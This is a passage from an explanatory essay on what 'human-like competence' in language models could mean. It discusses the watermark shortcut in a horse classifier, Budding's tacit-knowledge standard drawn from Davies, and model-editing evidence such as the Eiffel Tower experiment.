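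The timing offers a weak clue. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The research literature did not improve that abruptly, so the change probably came from training by trial and error, longer reasoning or better use of results. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring the computing they used, kept improving at the old pace.

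### What "human-like competence" could mean

When people say that a model has human-like competence, they may mean that it does the job as well as a person, that it learned the job as a person does, or that it has something like a person's experience of the job. One of these can be true without the others. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' performance on TasteVal, but it learned by predicting trillions of words, which no expert has done.

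Even systems that perform equally well on a test may not have the same ability. One image program labelled pictures of horses correctly because the horse pictures in its collection carried a watermark. It would have failed on pictures of horses without the watermark. To tell such a program from one that recognises horses, researchers have to vary the test or examine how the program works internally.

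The philosopher Céline Budding has proposed a standard for what they should look for. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) borrows Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which places it between merely conforming to a rule and knowing the rule explicitly. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, as the image program's did. It has explicit knowledge if the rule is written down inside it for use, as in an old-fashioned database of facts. It has tacit knowledge if nobody wrote the rule down inside it, but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour that fits it.

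Budding's main example is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They located the part of a language model that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and changed it to link the tower to Berlin. The model then produced text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This single change altered answers to related questions, which suggests that the model used one structure to produce them all. The experiments that altered an Othello network's representation of the board provide similar evidence. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions, and Budding calls the evidence that they do preliminary.

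This differs from what Polanyi meant, because his cyclist can ride but cannot say how, while a language model can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Davies's term describes how a system stores what it knows. Some philosophers doubt that this counts as knowledge, since a system could fit Davies's description without having the concepts needed to state the rule. In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul drew a related distinction, calling what a model needs to perform tasks "instrumental knowledge" and asking how far it includes knowledge of the world that the words describe.

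A model can meet Budding's standard whether it gets the right structure by predicting text, by trial and error or from another model. Meeting the standard also doesn't show whether a model has conscious experience. A robot with a camera may come to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones perfectly, as Mary could have done with an instrument in her black-and-white room, but whether there is anything it is like for the robot to see red would remain a separate question.
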